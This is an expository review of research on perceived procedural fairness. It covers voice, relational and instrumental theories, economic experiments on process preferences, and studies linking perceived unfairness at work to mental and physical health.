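# Perceived fairness, well-being and social behaviour, and whether people's own preferences help decide if a process is fair

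## What is perceived fairness, and how does it differ from fairness itself?

Perceived fairness is a person's judgment that a decision, or the process behind it, is fair. That judgment may be mistaken. Social psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, among litigants, employees and people who have dealt with the police, usually under the name "procedural justice". They start from the idea that people ask two questions about a decision that affects them: "Was that good?" and "Was that fair?", as Colquitt words them in a 2012 review of workplace research. *Organizational Justice*, the review, reports that hundreds of studies have found the two answers to be distinct.

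Philosophers and lawyers study the same processes, but they want to know which procedures really are just. In *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021) call their work normative and the psychologists' work empirical, and argue that the empirical findings need a moral theory alongside them. The two kinds of work are easy to confuse because both groups use the words "fair" and "just" for what they study.

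### One flat, two offices

Suppose two people who are equally eligible and equally in need apply for one subsidised flat. In one town, an official tosses a coin in front of them both. In another, an official reads the two names and picks one on a whim. Her whims are as unpredictable as the coin, so each applicant has a 50% chance in either town. An applicant who would still rather be in the town with the coin has a process preference, meaning a preference for one way of deciding over another when the expected results are the same.

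A process is the way somebody reaches a decision, including who decides, what information and rule they use, and what chance others have to speak or appeal. The outcome is what people end up with, which here is a flat or no flat. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, not an onlooker or the official who runs the procedure. Procedural fairness is the fairness of the process. Outcome fairness, which many psychologists call distributive justice, is the fairness of who gets what.

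Outcome favourability is how good the result is for a given person. Whoever gets the flat has a favourable outcome in either town. But if the winner already had a decent home and the loser was sleeping in a car, most people would consider that favourable outcome unfair. People also disagree about what makes an outcome fair. Welsh (2004), in *Perceptions of Fairness in Negotiation*, lists four competing principles: equal shares, more for those who need more, more for those who contributed more, and a "generosity" principle on which no one should come out ahead of the others. Nobody can split a single flat, and applicants with equal claims are equal in need and contribution. So the loser's only complaint about the outcome can be that they lost, and whatever is wrong with the second office must be in its process.

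People do draw these distinctions in practice, though not cleanly. Colquitt describes a 1986 study in which Jerald Greenberg asked managers for the most important reason a performance evaluation had been especially fair or unfair. Other managers sorted the answers into categories, and a further group rated how much each category mattered. The ratings fell into two clusters, one for features of the process, such as consistent standards and the ability to challenge the evaluation, and one for features of the outcome, such as whether the rating matched the work. In 1989 Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky asked factory employees about their latest pay rise. Employees' views of the process better predicted their commitment to the firm and trust in their supervisor, while their views of the outcome better predicted their satisfaction with the pay.

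Still, meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) find a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between ratings of process and ratings of outcome, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this is because fair processes tend to yield fair outcomes or because one impression influences the other.

### What people look for in a process

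Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six rules that people use to judge a way of allocating things. Neither housing office satisfies all six.

| Rule | What it asks for | Public coin toss | Official's whim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, every time | Yes | No |
| Bias suppression | The decider's interests and prejudices stay out | Yes | Nothing keeps them out |
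| Accuracy | The decision rests on good information | Uses none | Uses almost none |
| Correctability | Somebody can challenge and reverse a bad decision | Witnesses can object to a botched toss | An appeal would have no standard to invoke |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the concerns of those affected | Neither applicant has a say | Neither applicant has a say |
| Ethicality | The process fits ordinary moral standards | Arguably | Doubtful |

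Meyerson and colleagues use the coin toss as an example of how not to decide whether an accused person is guilty. The objection is plain in that case, since there is a fact to find and the toss does nothing to find it. When two applicants have equal claims, there is no such fact, so the coin's failure on accuracy matters less. The six rules therefore work better as a checklist than as a score, because how much each one matters depends on what the decision is about.

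Later researchers added to the list or gave parts of it more weight. Voice, the chance to state one's case to the decision-maker whether or not it influences the result, became prominent through John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's courtroom experiments in the 1970s. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, looking at recruitment, observed that people also interact when a decision is made, and that the authority can be polite or rude, candid or evasive. Psychologists now often consider respectful treatment and honest explanation separately. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected people's judgments of fairness.

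Welsh reports striking agreement across countries and settings on four signs of a fair process: a chance to tell one's story, a decision-maker who considers it, even-handedness, and dignified treatment. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, gives a similar list of voice, neutrality, trust and respect. Neither list includes accuracy or correctability, two of Leventhal's six criteria. One possible reason is that people can see whether an official is courteous and attentive, but it is much harder for them to tell whether her information was correct or whether she treated last week's applicants the same way.

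### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure perceived fairness by asking people to answer a set of questions on a numbered scale, then combining the answers into a score. A question for the flat applicants might read "How far could you put your case to the official before she decided?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). In a 1993 study that Welsh cites, Debra Shapiro and Jeanne Brett asked people who had brought grievances whether the third party had understood the grievance, been impartial, and seriously considered their feelings and opinions. They also asked directly whether the third party had been fair.

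*How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015), a review of the rules behind fairness judgments, distinguishes two ways to measure perceived fairness. Researchers can ask people directly how fair a process was, or ask indirectly whether it had some feature, such as impartiality, that the researchers expect people to find fair. An office can learn what to fix from the indirect questions, but they assume that the researchers have chosen the features people care about. For example, an applicant who thinks a coin toss is perfectly fair would still have to give it the lowest mark when asked whether applicants could put their case.

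In 2001 Colquitt tested a scale with separate items for process, outcome, respect and explanation, and in two samples this four-part division fitted the answers better than any coarser one. Other surveys find less structure. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Procedural Justice in Citizens’ Subjective Experiences*, examined how people in Schenectady and Syracuse, New York, judged their contacts with the police. The answers to nine items correlated so strongly that they formed a single index, and 60 to 65% of respondents scored in its high range. The index was also highly reliable, which means that the answers were consistent across items, not that they matched what the officers did.

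Studies of how perceived fairness affects people also need to measure well-being, a word researchers use for at least three things. Life satisfaction is how a person rates their life as a whole, often with a single number from 0 to 10. Mood, or "affect", is how much pleasant or unpleasant feeling they have now or have had lately. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) used it as one of the two main perspectives in a large meta-analysis. Health covers illness and symptoms, whether the person reports them or a doctor records them. The applicant who loses on a whim might be furious for a week, rate his life exactly as before and never fall ill, so an effect on mood doesn't establish an effect on health. If he ends up worse off on any of these measures than he would have been after losing the coin toss, the difference is procedural utility, which is the well-being that comes from how a result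 came about, apart from the result itself.

### Is fairness just a matter of perception?

Some definitions suggest that a process is fair if people perceive it as fair. *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (Fehr and Wu, 2026) defines procedural fairness as "the perceived fairness of the process by which decisions are made". Colquitt and colleagues conflate two things by defining procedural justice as both the perceived fairness of a process and the degree to which it is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to voice. These definitions do little harm as labels for what psychologists measure. Tyler and Meares, writing about the legal system in 2014, are more careful. They say they are concerned with people's judgments of procedure, which they distinguish from its objective features.

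Welsh goes further and concludes that fairness is "largely a matter of perception", but her own best evidence suggests otherwise. In one experiment she describes, participants learned the facts of a road accident, decided what a fair settlement would be, and only then found out whether they would negotiate as the injured motorcyclist or as the driver. Nearly every pair settled. Among other participants, who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists generally thought a large award fair, the drivers tended to think a small one fair, and the pairs had great trouble agreeing.

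Welsh takes this to show that fairness lies in the eye of the self-interested beholder. But she also calls the effect a bias, which it is only if the role a person draws should make no difference to what settlement is fair. If perceiving a settlement as fair made it fair, the motorcyclist and the driver would both be right and have nothing to argue about. A sceptic could answer that there is no right settlement, only the view people take before they have a stake, but even that view is a standard by which either party can be wrong.

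The same goes for a process. An applicant who loses the toss may be convinced that the official used a weighted coin. He perceives the toss as unfair, and anyone can test the coin to find out whether he is right.

### Effect, evidence or ingredient

Perceived fairness could matter in three ways when we assess a process, and much of the dispute over whether people's preferences should count depends on distinguishing them.

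Believing that a process was fair may make people more willing to accept its decision, especially an unfavourable one. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, and Welsh cites studies in which people were also more likely to comply with the decision.

Perceived fairness may be evidence of actual fairness. If many applicants report that the official never opened their files, that is a reason to believe she did not. The strength of that evidence depends on what the applicants could see, and on whether they are judging the process or only the result. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found that people's perceptions of how university topics were allocated depended on whether the outcome was favourable, not on whether an AI or a human had decided. Welsh cites an older finding from small claims courts in Maine, where litigants' views of how fair an adjudicated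 outcome was closely followed how far they had won or lost. Ratings that follow the result so closely provide little evidence about how the decision was made.

People's perception of a process may instead be part of what makes it fair. On this view, a process is less fair because its decision subjects reject it, even if they understand it correctly and suffer no harm.

Showing that perceived fairness has effects does not show that it is part of what makes a process fair. Suppose the whimsical official gives each applicant half an hour, listens closely, picks on a whim, and sends the loser a considerate letter full of invented reasons. Both applicants rate her as very fair, and the loser accepts the decision and sleeps well. Every benefit of perceived fairness is present, but she still chose on a whim and lied about it. The man who wrongly believes the coin was weighted is the reverse case,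 since the toss was fair but his distress is real. In both cases, the belief would have the same effects whether it was true or false. Better experiments would not solve this problem, because the cleanest way to show that a perception has effects is to change the perception while keeping the process the same. Such an experiment cannot show whether the process was fair.

Perceived fairness may affect people's well-being and behaviour, but treating it as part of what makes a process fair also requires a moral premise about what decision-makers owe people. The established theories do not directly supply that premise. Meyerson and colleagues describe two main families of theories. Instrumental accounts, such as those of Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls, hold that a just legal procedure is one that tends to reach the correct result. Dignitarian accounts, such as those of Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron,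 hold that a hearing respects the accused as someone who can reason and explain himself, and that he is owed a hearing even when his guilt is certain. Neither family judges a procedure by whether the accused is satisfied with it. A dignitarian would presumably object to a trial without a hearing even if the defendant did not mind.

The effects may still be a reason to choose one process over another. If being rejected on a whim made applicants ill and losing a coin toss did not, a town would have a good reason to use the coin toss. That reason would concern the applicants' health, so even someone who thought the two processes equally fair could accept it.

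## Why do people care how a decision is made, and not only what it gives them?

The applicant who prefers the town with the coin has a 50% chance of the flat in either town, so he can't be after better odds. Yet the first researchers to study such preferences systematically, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, argued in *Procedural Justice* (1975) that people care about process because they want control over what happens to them, and that they want control because it brings better results.

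### Control as a means to a better result

Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, the power to decide the outcome, from process control, the power to shape what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research, sorts the main ways of resolving a dispute by who holds each kind of control.

| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the decision |
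| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and a third party | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A third party |
| Inquisitorial trial | A third party | A third party |

Thibaut and Walker gave American students descriptions of conflicts and several ways to resolve them. They left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that the students wouldn't just pick the system they knew. A strong majority still chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest, and later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. If people have to hand the decision to someone else, the next best thing may be to control what that person hears. Psychologists call this the instrumental explanation.

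The instrumental explanation is about getting one's way rather than getting the right answer. In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, the adversarial format gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts than the inquisitorial format did, so a disputant who mainly wanted the truth to come out would have some reason to prefer the inquisitor. Later findings that MacCoun reviews also fit this explanation. For example, disputants often prefer to keep control of the decision itself when they have strong bargaining power.

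### Voice that comes too late

If people value having a say only because it can change the decision, they should not value it once the decision is final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set 179 undergraduates a target for a work task. Some could give their opinion before she set it, some only afterwards, when it could not change the target, and some not at all.

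Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to influence it, and then those who had no say. So the chance of influence mattered, but having a say raised the ratings even without it. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of having a say.

A defender of the instrumental explanation can reasonably reply that people who speak after a decision often believe they might still affect it, as Debra Shapiro and Jeanne Brett pointed out in 2005. If some of the students weren't fully convinced that the target was final, speaking late would still have seemed worthwhile to them.

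Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people care how decisions are made. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of car-accident claims by sending them to quick, informal, non-binding arbitration. Officials expected arbitration to replace trials, but MacCoun recounts that it mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45% of cases. Cases also took longer to finish. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. People may like to think they are above caring about money, and a hearing also gives them a neutral opinion of what their claim is worth. But the surge in hearings is hard to explain purely as a search for lower costs or larger payouts.

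### Treatment as a sign of standing

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a reason people might want a hearing even when it can't influence the decision. In the relational account they developed between 1988 and 1992, group members must leave some decisions to others, who may neglect or exclude them. Members can gauge that risk from how an authority treats them. They can infer whether the group regards them as full members from whether the authority hears them out or dismisses them, and they would want to know this even if the decision were already final.

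If this is right, people should care more about how their own group treats them than about how outsiders do. MacCoun cites a study of American workers and a study of Japanese and Western teachers of English in Japan. In both, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, and a favourable outcome mattered more in conflicts between groups. In another survey, about disputes between union members of various ethnicities and their supervisors, members who thought the procedure fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision. This did not hold for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. The pattern is hard to explain instrumentally, since a chance to influence the result is just as useful when the decision-maker is an outsider.

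Surveys can't rule out other differences between the groups, so experiments that change how people see themselves are useful. Sedikides, Hart and De Cremer describe one in *The self in procedural fairness*. People with an unclear sense of who they were reacted more strongly than others to how fair a procedure was, becoming more willing to cooperate after a fair one and less willing after an unfair one. This difference disappeared when participants first spent a few minutes listing three of their own good qualities, but not when they listed three features of the room. This suggests that people use procedures partly to reassure themselves, and need them less when they have another source of reassurance.

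The evidence on self-esteem is less consistent. Sedikides and colleagues report that some studies found stronger reactions among people with high self-esteem and others among people with low self-esteem, perhaps because researchers measured it in different ways. A theory that treatment matters because of what it implies about a person's worth should eventually explain who reacts most.

### Process as a substitute for trust

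The flat applicants don't know whether the official is honest, and they may never see each other's files. Kees van den Bos and Lind argued that people in this position use whatever information they have. If the official listens carefully, applicants take that as a sign that they can trust her with the decision. This is called fairness heuristic theory (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). It implies that voice should have less effect when people can get the missing information some other way.

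MacCoun reports a series of experiments in which it did. Voice had less effect on people's judgments when:

- they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy;
- they knew what other people had received, and so could judge their own outcome directly;
- they learned the outcome before they learned about the process;
- nothing had reminded them of uncertainty;
- nobody had mentioned voice, as opposed to openly refusing it.

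The finding about trustworthiness is the most useful for deciding between the theories, because voice mattered less even when people knew that the authority was untrustworthy. If being ignored hurt simply because it was an insult, it should still hurt when the authority is known to be untrustworthy. The finding about open refusal is less useful. A refusal gives people more information than silence does, but it is also more of a snub, so the relational account fits it equally well.

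These experiments usually weakened the effect of voice without eliminating it. They also don't show how often the same conditions occur in ordinary life. A losing applicant usually has little idea whether the official is trustworthy, and MacCoun suspects that these conditions are the exception. He also thinks the theory and the relational account share a basic motive, since in both, people are trying to find out whether they are safe when someone else has power over them. But the two accounts disagree about whether a person already sure of the answer would still care about being heard.

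### Do people with a voice expect to win?

Researchers argued for decades over whether people value voice, or a say in a decision, because it makes them expect a better outcome. Apparently no one had tested this by giving some people a voice and asking what they expected to get until Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) did so in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*. They gave 129 undergraduates five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students could then write down why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that the experimenter was skipping this usual step, and wrote about their home town instead.

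Students with a voice were about 0.6 standard deviations more confident of winning than those without one. As a group, they were wrong to be more confident, because half of the participants would lose however well everyone argued. They also rated the process as fairer, giving it 6.88 on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 6.48 from those without a voice.

Thibaut and Walker were right that voice raises people's hopes, but those hopes didn't explain why people thought the process was fair. Students' confidence was almost unrelated to their fairness ratings, with a correlation of only 0.035.

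In a second experiment, with 355 participants, Hildreth and colleagues also asked people how valued and respected the experience had made them feel. This feeling statistically accounted for much of the gap in fairness ratings between people who had a voice and people whom the experimenter had openly denied one. But neither feeling valued nor expecting to win explained the gap when the experimenter had never mentioned voice.

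That is only modest support for the relational account. The scale for feeling valued included questions such as whether the experimenter cared about the participant's well-being, and the fairness scale included a question about how fairly the participant had been treated. Someone who felt warmly towards the experimenter would probably score high on both, and the two scales correlated at 0.67. The evidence against the hope of winning as the explanation is stronger than the evidence for respect.

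### Who reacts most to being heard

Van Prooijen, De Cremer and colleagues (2008), in *The egocentric nature of procedural justice*, found that generous people cared less about fair process than self-interested people did. They first had students make nine choices about how to divide points with a stranger. One option might give 480 points to each, another 540 to the student and 280 to the stranger, and a third 480 to the student and 80 to the stranger. Students who consistently chose equal splits were classed as "prosocial". Those who consistently maximised their own points, or their lead over the stranger, were classed as "proself".

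The students then did a counting task, after which the experimenter was supposedly going to hand out tickets for a €50 lottery. Some could say how many tickets they thought they should get, and the rest were told they could not. All of them then rated how fairly the experimenter had treated them, from 1 to 7.

| | With a voice | Without a voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proself students | 4.28 | 2.75 |
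| Prosocial students | 3.15 | 3.26 |

Voice made a large difference to the proself students and almost none to the prosocial ones. A second experiment gave a similar result. In a third, being denied voice increased both types' desire for revenge against their group, but more so among the proself students.

Van Prooijen and colleagues don't think the instrumental explanation can fully account for this, even though selfish people presumably want voice in order to get more. The two types didn't reliably differ in how many tickets they asked for. In a survey of Dutch employees, perceived fairness of the process also predicted job satisfaction more strongly among proself people, even after controlling for how fair the employees thought their pay was. Self-centred people may want respect for themselves as well as money.

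But the experiments were a rather narrow test of the moral alternative. In the first two, voice only let students say how many tickets they themselves should get. Prosocial people might not see that as a matter of justice, but might still mind a great deal if an authority heard some people and ignored others. The participants didn't know how the experimenter was treating anyone else. By contrast, MacCoun cites a 1984 study in which American first graders disapproved of a mother who, without first asking a witness, punished her child for breaking a vase. The first graders had nothing to gain and their own standing wasn't at issue, so at least some concern about process seems to be moral.

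The people in these studies probably had several motives at once. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's desire to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority they would complain to. There may be no single ranking of motives that holds in all settings.

### The same result by a different route

Psychologists rarely hold people's expected results exactly equal, and as long as voice might improve the result, some doubt remains about whether people value the process for itself. Economists can control this more tightly. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, used three simple games in which a proposer and a responder share €6. The proposer can offer an equal split or a generous one that leaves her with only a tenth of the money. The games differ in what the responder can do:

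- In the dictator game, the proposer's choice stands. The responder can register agreement or disagreement, but it has no effect.
- In the yes-no game, the responder accepts or rejects the offer without knowing which one it is. If he rejects it, neither of them gets anything.
- In the ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before he accepts or rejects it. Again, rejection leaves both with nothing.

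A self-interested proposer offers the equal split in every game, and a responder who can't do worse than half has no good reason to reject. So all three games should end with each player getting €3. The standard economic theories, whether they assume that people are selfish, are altruistic, dislike inequality or return kindness, all imply that players who expect this should be indifferent between the games.

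The experimenters had 352 students compare the ultimatum game with one of the other two games. The students made choices in both roles, learned which role they would actually have, and then said whether they preferred either game. They could also offer to pay 15 cents to get the game they preferred. The experimenters paid them separately for correctly guessing how four randomly chosen players in the other role had behaved.

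Chlaß and colleagues then looked at the 140 students who acted the same way in both games and expected everyone else to do the same. These students should have had no preference between the games, but 59% of them stated one and 21% were willing to pay for it.

| Preference | Stated it | Would pay for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator over ultimatum | 58% | 25% |
| Ultimatum over dictator | 7% | 3% |
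| Yes-no over ultimatum | 34% | 14% |
| Ultimatum over yes-no | 21% | 3% |

The most popular choice was the dictator game, which gives one party no power. Students who chose it tended to explain that nobody could end up with nothing. Their preference is about process, but it is hardly a preference for voice or equal rights.

The preference may not be entirely about process either. By the experimenters' estimate, a student who guessed that all four responders would accept might have been only 80% sure. A proposer with even a slight fear of rejection has a financial reason to remove the responder's veto, and the preference was much more common among proposers (28 of 35) than among responders (7 of 25).

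The preference for the yes-no game is better evidence. Proposers were, if anything, slightly more confident of acceptance in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection would have pushed them towards that game instead. The yes-no game gives each player two options and leaves both equally uninformed. Proposers who chose it relied more on arguments about equal rights in a separate test of moral judgment. Responders who chose it mostly seemed to find it simpler. Some of these comparisons involve only about 20 people, so people's motives are less certain than their preference.

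*A decision science blind to decision procedures would be "unfair"* (DeCaro and Johnson, 2010) also found that people accepted lower economic returns in exchange for a say in the decision. Feeling free and respected explained why the procedure affected how they saw the outcome.

### Before and after the result

The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Both children agree that she should toss a coin. Benjamin loses, then complains that it is unfair for only Abigail to have a sweet. If most people are like Benjamin, they may prefer a fair process only until they lose.

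In one laboratory experiment, 202 participants were in roughly this position. A random draw proposed giving one player €9 and the other €1, with each equally likely to get the €9. The proposal took effect only if both accepted it, and otherwise each got €2. A player who considers only the final amounts, whether from selfishness or a preference for equality, will reject the €1, but one who considers the whole process can accept it, because each player can expect €5 on average if both always accept.

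Before the draw, 42% of participants said they would accept the bad result. Among those who decided only after losing, 27% accepted it. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. The experimenters also let those who had decided in advance change their minds. Of the 21 who had agreed to accept the bad result and then got it, 10 backed out.

A minority kept to the process view even when it cost them money. Some of them may simply have liked that the unequal split paid out €10 in total and the equal one only €4. James Andreoni and colleagues found a bigger change in preferences among neutral people allocating money between two families. These people strongly favoured equal chances before an initial draw, but cared much less about them once the draw had favoured one family.

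Psychologists have found a shift in the other direction. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind reported in 1999 that people chose the procedures they expected to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged procedures by how well the authority had treated them. The findings probably differ because the players could still undo a bad result by rejecting it, which gave them a reason to focus on the money. People who can no longer change the outcome have little left to judge except their treatment, and MacCoun notes that they may also be making the best of it. In both cases, their answers depend on whether researchers ask before or after the decision.

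### Results described with their history

Whether Benjamin is being inconsistent or has just learned what losing is like depends on what counts as a result. Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes culmination outcomes, which are bare results, from comprehensive outcomes, which include how the results came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would love to sit in the most comfortable chair and is delighted if the host leads him to it, but won't rush to grab it himself. The culmination outcome is the same either way, since he ends up in the chair. The comprehensive outcomes differ, and he may sensibly want one and not the other.

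For the flat applicant, Sen's distinction turns two results into four. Here are some invented scores for how much he would value each.

| | Coin toss | Official's whim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He gets the flat | 11 | 10 |
| He doesn't get the flat | 3 | 0 |

The coin is worth one point to him if he wins the flat and three if he loses it. In a review of 45 studies, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld likewise found that fair process typically matters more when the outcome is bad. With a 50% chance in each town, he can expect 7 points from the coin and 5 from the whim. He would still prefer the coin if it gave him a somewhat lower chance of the flat, and would be indifferent only when that chance fell to 25%, since 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.

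One worry is that if any detail of a result's history can make it a different result, no set of choices is ever inconsistent, because nobody faces the same options twice. Economists normally require that someone who picks A when B is available doesn't pick B on another occasion when A is available (the weak axiom of revealed preference).

*Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* argues that principles that count only bare results, which are at the heart of consequentialism, are unacceptable as requirements of rationality because they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation. On that view, the applicant who pays for a coin toss isn't irrational, though he may be a poor consequentialist.

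Sandbu (2007) shows in *Valuing Processes* that preferences that take process into account can still produce orderly choices, in the sense of satisfying the weak axiom, if certain separability conditions hold. Separability means, broadly, that a person's ranking of one thing doesn't depend on how another turns out.

The applicant's scores pass this test. He prefers having the flat to not having it under either process, and he prefers the coin whether he wins or loses. His preference for the coin is stronger in one case than in the other, but only its direction matters for the test.

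Now suppose that he would be flattered if the official picked him personally, and would give that result 12 points instead of 10. He still prefers the coin before the decision, by 7 points to 6. But he prefers the whim if he knows that he will win and the coin if he knows that he will lose. Someone who recorded only his choice of process would see him choose the coin on one occasion and the whim on another. He still has a sensible ranking of all four results, but his preference between the two processes now depends on whether he knows he will win or lose. Separability is therefore partly a psychological claim, and people like Benjamin give some reason to doubt that it always holds.

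Sandbu also argues that a process can be valued in a way other than for its results or for itself. It may have value only because it has a job to do, even though that value doesn't come from doing the job well. He calls this dependent non-instrumental value, and explains it by what a process symbolises about the outcome or what it is evidence of. A coin toss that decides who gets the flat can symbolise that the applicant's claim is as good as the other applicant's, even though it doesn't improve his chances. He wouldn't care about the toss if it decided nothing.

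The students who spoke too late in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment are harder to explain. If they believed what the experimenter told them, they knew their opinions could no longer affect the target, but they still thought the procedure was fairer because they had given them. Perhaps they took being heard as evidence of what she thought of them.

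## Does feeling unfairly treated harm well-being?

People who feel unfairly treated are, on average, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than people who don't. The treatment probably causes some of that difference, but its effect on mood looks small, and the evidence that unfairness causes physical illness is weak. Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where researchers can follow the same people for years. Employees deal with the same boss and procedures every day, so the findings may overstate the effect of a single decision, such as the one about the flat.

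A simple correlation is easy to find and often large. Herr, Deyerl and Diehl (2025), in *The UFair Questionnaire*, asked 1,105 students in Germany to rate 20 statements about unfairness at their university, and also asked about symptoms of depression. The statements covered results (grades), process (admission to courses, complaints) and treatment by lecturers. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on unfairness scored almost half a standard deviation higher on depression (0.485). But four things could produce that number even if unfairness harmed nobody:

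- Low mood may make people see more unfairness (reverse causation).
- Both answers come from the same questionnaire, and some people tick the gloomy end of every scale (shared-method bias).
- Bad surroundings may cause both. An understaffed department may exhaust its students and also lose their complaints.
- Results may drive the fairness ratings. A student who fails an exam may be miserable about failing and also call the marking unfair.

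The students' answers show a hint of shared-method bias. All 20 statements seemed to measure the same thing, so students who disliked the grading also tended to find their lecturers insincere and to say they couldn't file a complaint. This may be because some universities are bad in every respect or because some students are dissatisfied with everything.

Researchers have ways to deal with each of these problems, though few studies deal with more than two.

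| Design | Low mood colours the ratings | Same questionnaire | Bad surroundings | Results drive the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One survey at one time | Not solved | Not solved | Adjustment only | Not solved |
| Following people who start out healthy | Partly solved | Not solved | Adjustment only | Not solved |
| Taking health from records or examinations | Not solved | Solved | Adjustment only | Not solved |
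| Using the average rating of a whole work unit | Mostly solved | Mostly solved | Adjustment only | Partly solved |
| Comparing people with themselves over time | Partly solved | Partly solved | Solved for whatever stays constant | Not solved |
| Assigning treatment at random | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved only if results are equal |

### Employees followed for years

The longest follow-up is of British civil servants in the Whitehall II study, which began in London in 1985. *Organizational justice and long-term metabolic trajectories* (Varga, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used data on 8,182 of them. At the start, the civil servants answered five questions about their superiors, such as whether their superiors listened to their problems and whether they were ever criticised unfairly. The questions covered how they were treated, not formal process or pay. Researchers then took body measurements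 and blood tests five times between 1991 and 2013.

The quarter with the highest scores had waists 1.7 cm smaller than the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, education, job grade and income. The average waist in the whole group grew by 11 cm over the period, so this is a modest difference. Their body mass index was 0.6 points lower and their diastolic blood pressure 1.1 mmHg lower. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, were about 7% lower and fasting insulin about 8% lower. (The abstract gives the triglyceride difference as 1.07 mmol/L, which can't be right, since that is nearly all the triglyceride a typical participant had. The detailed results are on a logarithmic scale and work out at 7%.)

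Five of the eleven results showed no clear difference: fasting glucose, systolic blood pressure and the three cholesterol measures.

The examinations rule out shared-method bias for the waist and blood measurements, but they rule out few other explanations. Nobody asked the civil servants again about their superiors, although many must have changed boss in 25 years. The gap was already there at the first examination, and Varga and colleagues didn't adjust for how heavy people were when they answered the questions. The same gap would appear if superiors treated overweight staff with less respect. The gap did widen afterwards, but only by about 0.01 points of body mass index a year.

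*The Association of Unfairness with Mental and Physical Health* (Resnicow, Patel and colleagues, 2021) summarises two other long-term studies of a general feeling of unfairness, not tied to process or pay. One followed 8,298 of the Whitehall civil servants for an average of 11 years. Those who agreed that they often felt unfairly treated had higher odds of clinically verified heart disease. In the other study, of 1,282 Dutch adults, those who reported more unfairness in 2008 were more likely to have declined in physical or mental health by 2010. They were also more likely to have declined since 2003, but part of that decline came before the researchers asked about unfairness.

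More studies have looked at mental health. *Adverse Psychosocial Work Environments and Depression* (Siegrist and Wege, 2020) describes a review of prospective studies, which measure fairness first and health later. Seven studies of disrespectful or unequal treatment found odds ratios of 1.2 to 1.6 for poor mental health. All six studies of unfair process found a significant association, with odds ratios of 1.4 to 1.9 in the five that reported them.

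An odds ratio compares the odds of an illness in two groups. If 10 in 100 fairly treated employees developed poor mental health, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.6 would mean about 12 to 15 in 100 among the unfairly treated, and a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9 about 13 to 17. Only one study in the review looked at whether mental health was linked to the fairness of what people received. The review didn't pool the results, and a later assessment rated the review's quality as low.

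Several studies published after the review were less encouraging. Finnish public employees who felt respectfully treated had 25 to 30% lower odds of long sick leave for anxiety disorders, but no lower odds of sick leave for depression. In another study with repeated measurements, the benefits of fairness appeared mainly among men who already had depressive symptoms.

### Prescriptions after a fall in fairness

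Persson, Eib and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of procedural justice on prospective antidepressant medication prescription*, linked survey answers from 4,374 Swedish workers to the national register of prescriptions. They measured how fair the decision process was by asking the workers in 2010 and again in 2012 to rate whether decisions at their workplace were accurate, consistent and open to correction, and whether the people affected had a say. They counted the lowest quarter of scores as low, left out anyone with a recent antidepressant prescription, and recorded which of the remaining workers got one by the end of 2014.

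| Rating of process in 2010 and 2012 | Workers | New prescriptions | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High both times | 2,648 | 85 (3.2%) | 1 (comparison group) |
| Fell from high to low | 535 | 30 (5.6%) | 1.79 (1.18 to 2.73) |
| Low both times | 645 | 30 (4.7%) | 1.46 (0.96 to 2.22) |
| Rose from low to high | 546 | 25 (4.6%) | 1.47 (0.94 to 2.30) |

A hazard ratio of 1.79 means that workers whose ratings fell started antidepressants at nearly 1.8 times the rate of the comparison group. The other two intervals include 1, so those differences could be due to chance.

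The three estimates are too close together and too imprecise to show whether a loss of fairness hurts more than a constant lack of it. If unfair processes harmed people through years of exposure, workers who gave low ratings both times should have fared worst, but there is no sign that they did. Persson and colleagues suggest that some of these workers may have got used to unfairness or fallen ill before the study began. When they put back the workers with earlier prescriptions, all three groups had significantly higher rates than the comparison group, but some of the workers put back may have been depressed before they gave low ratings.

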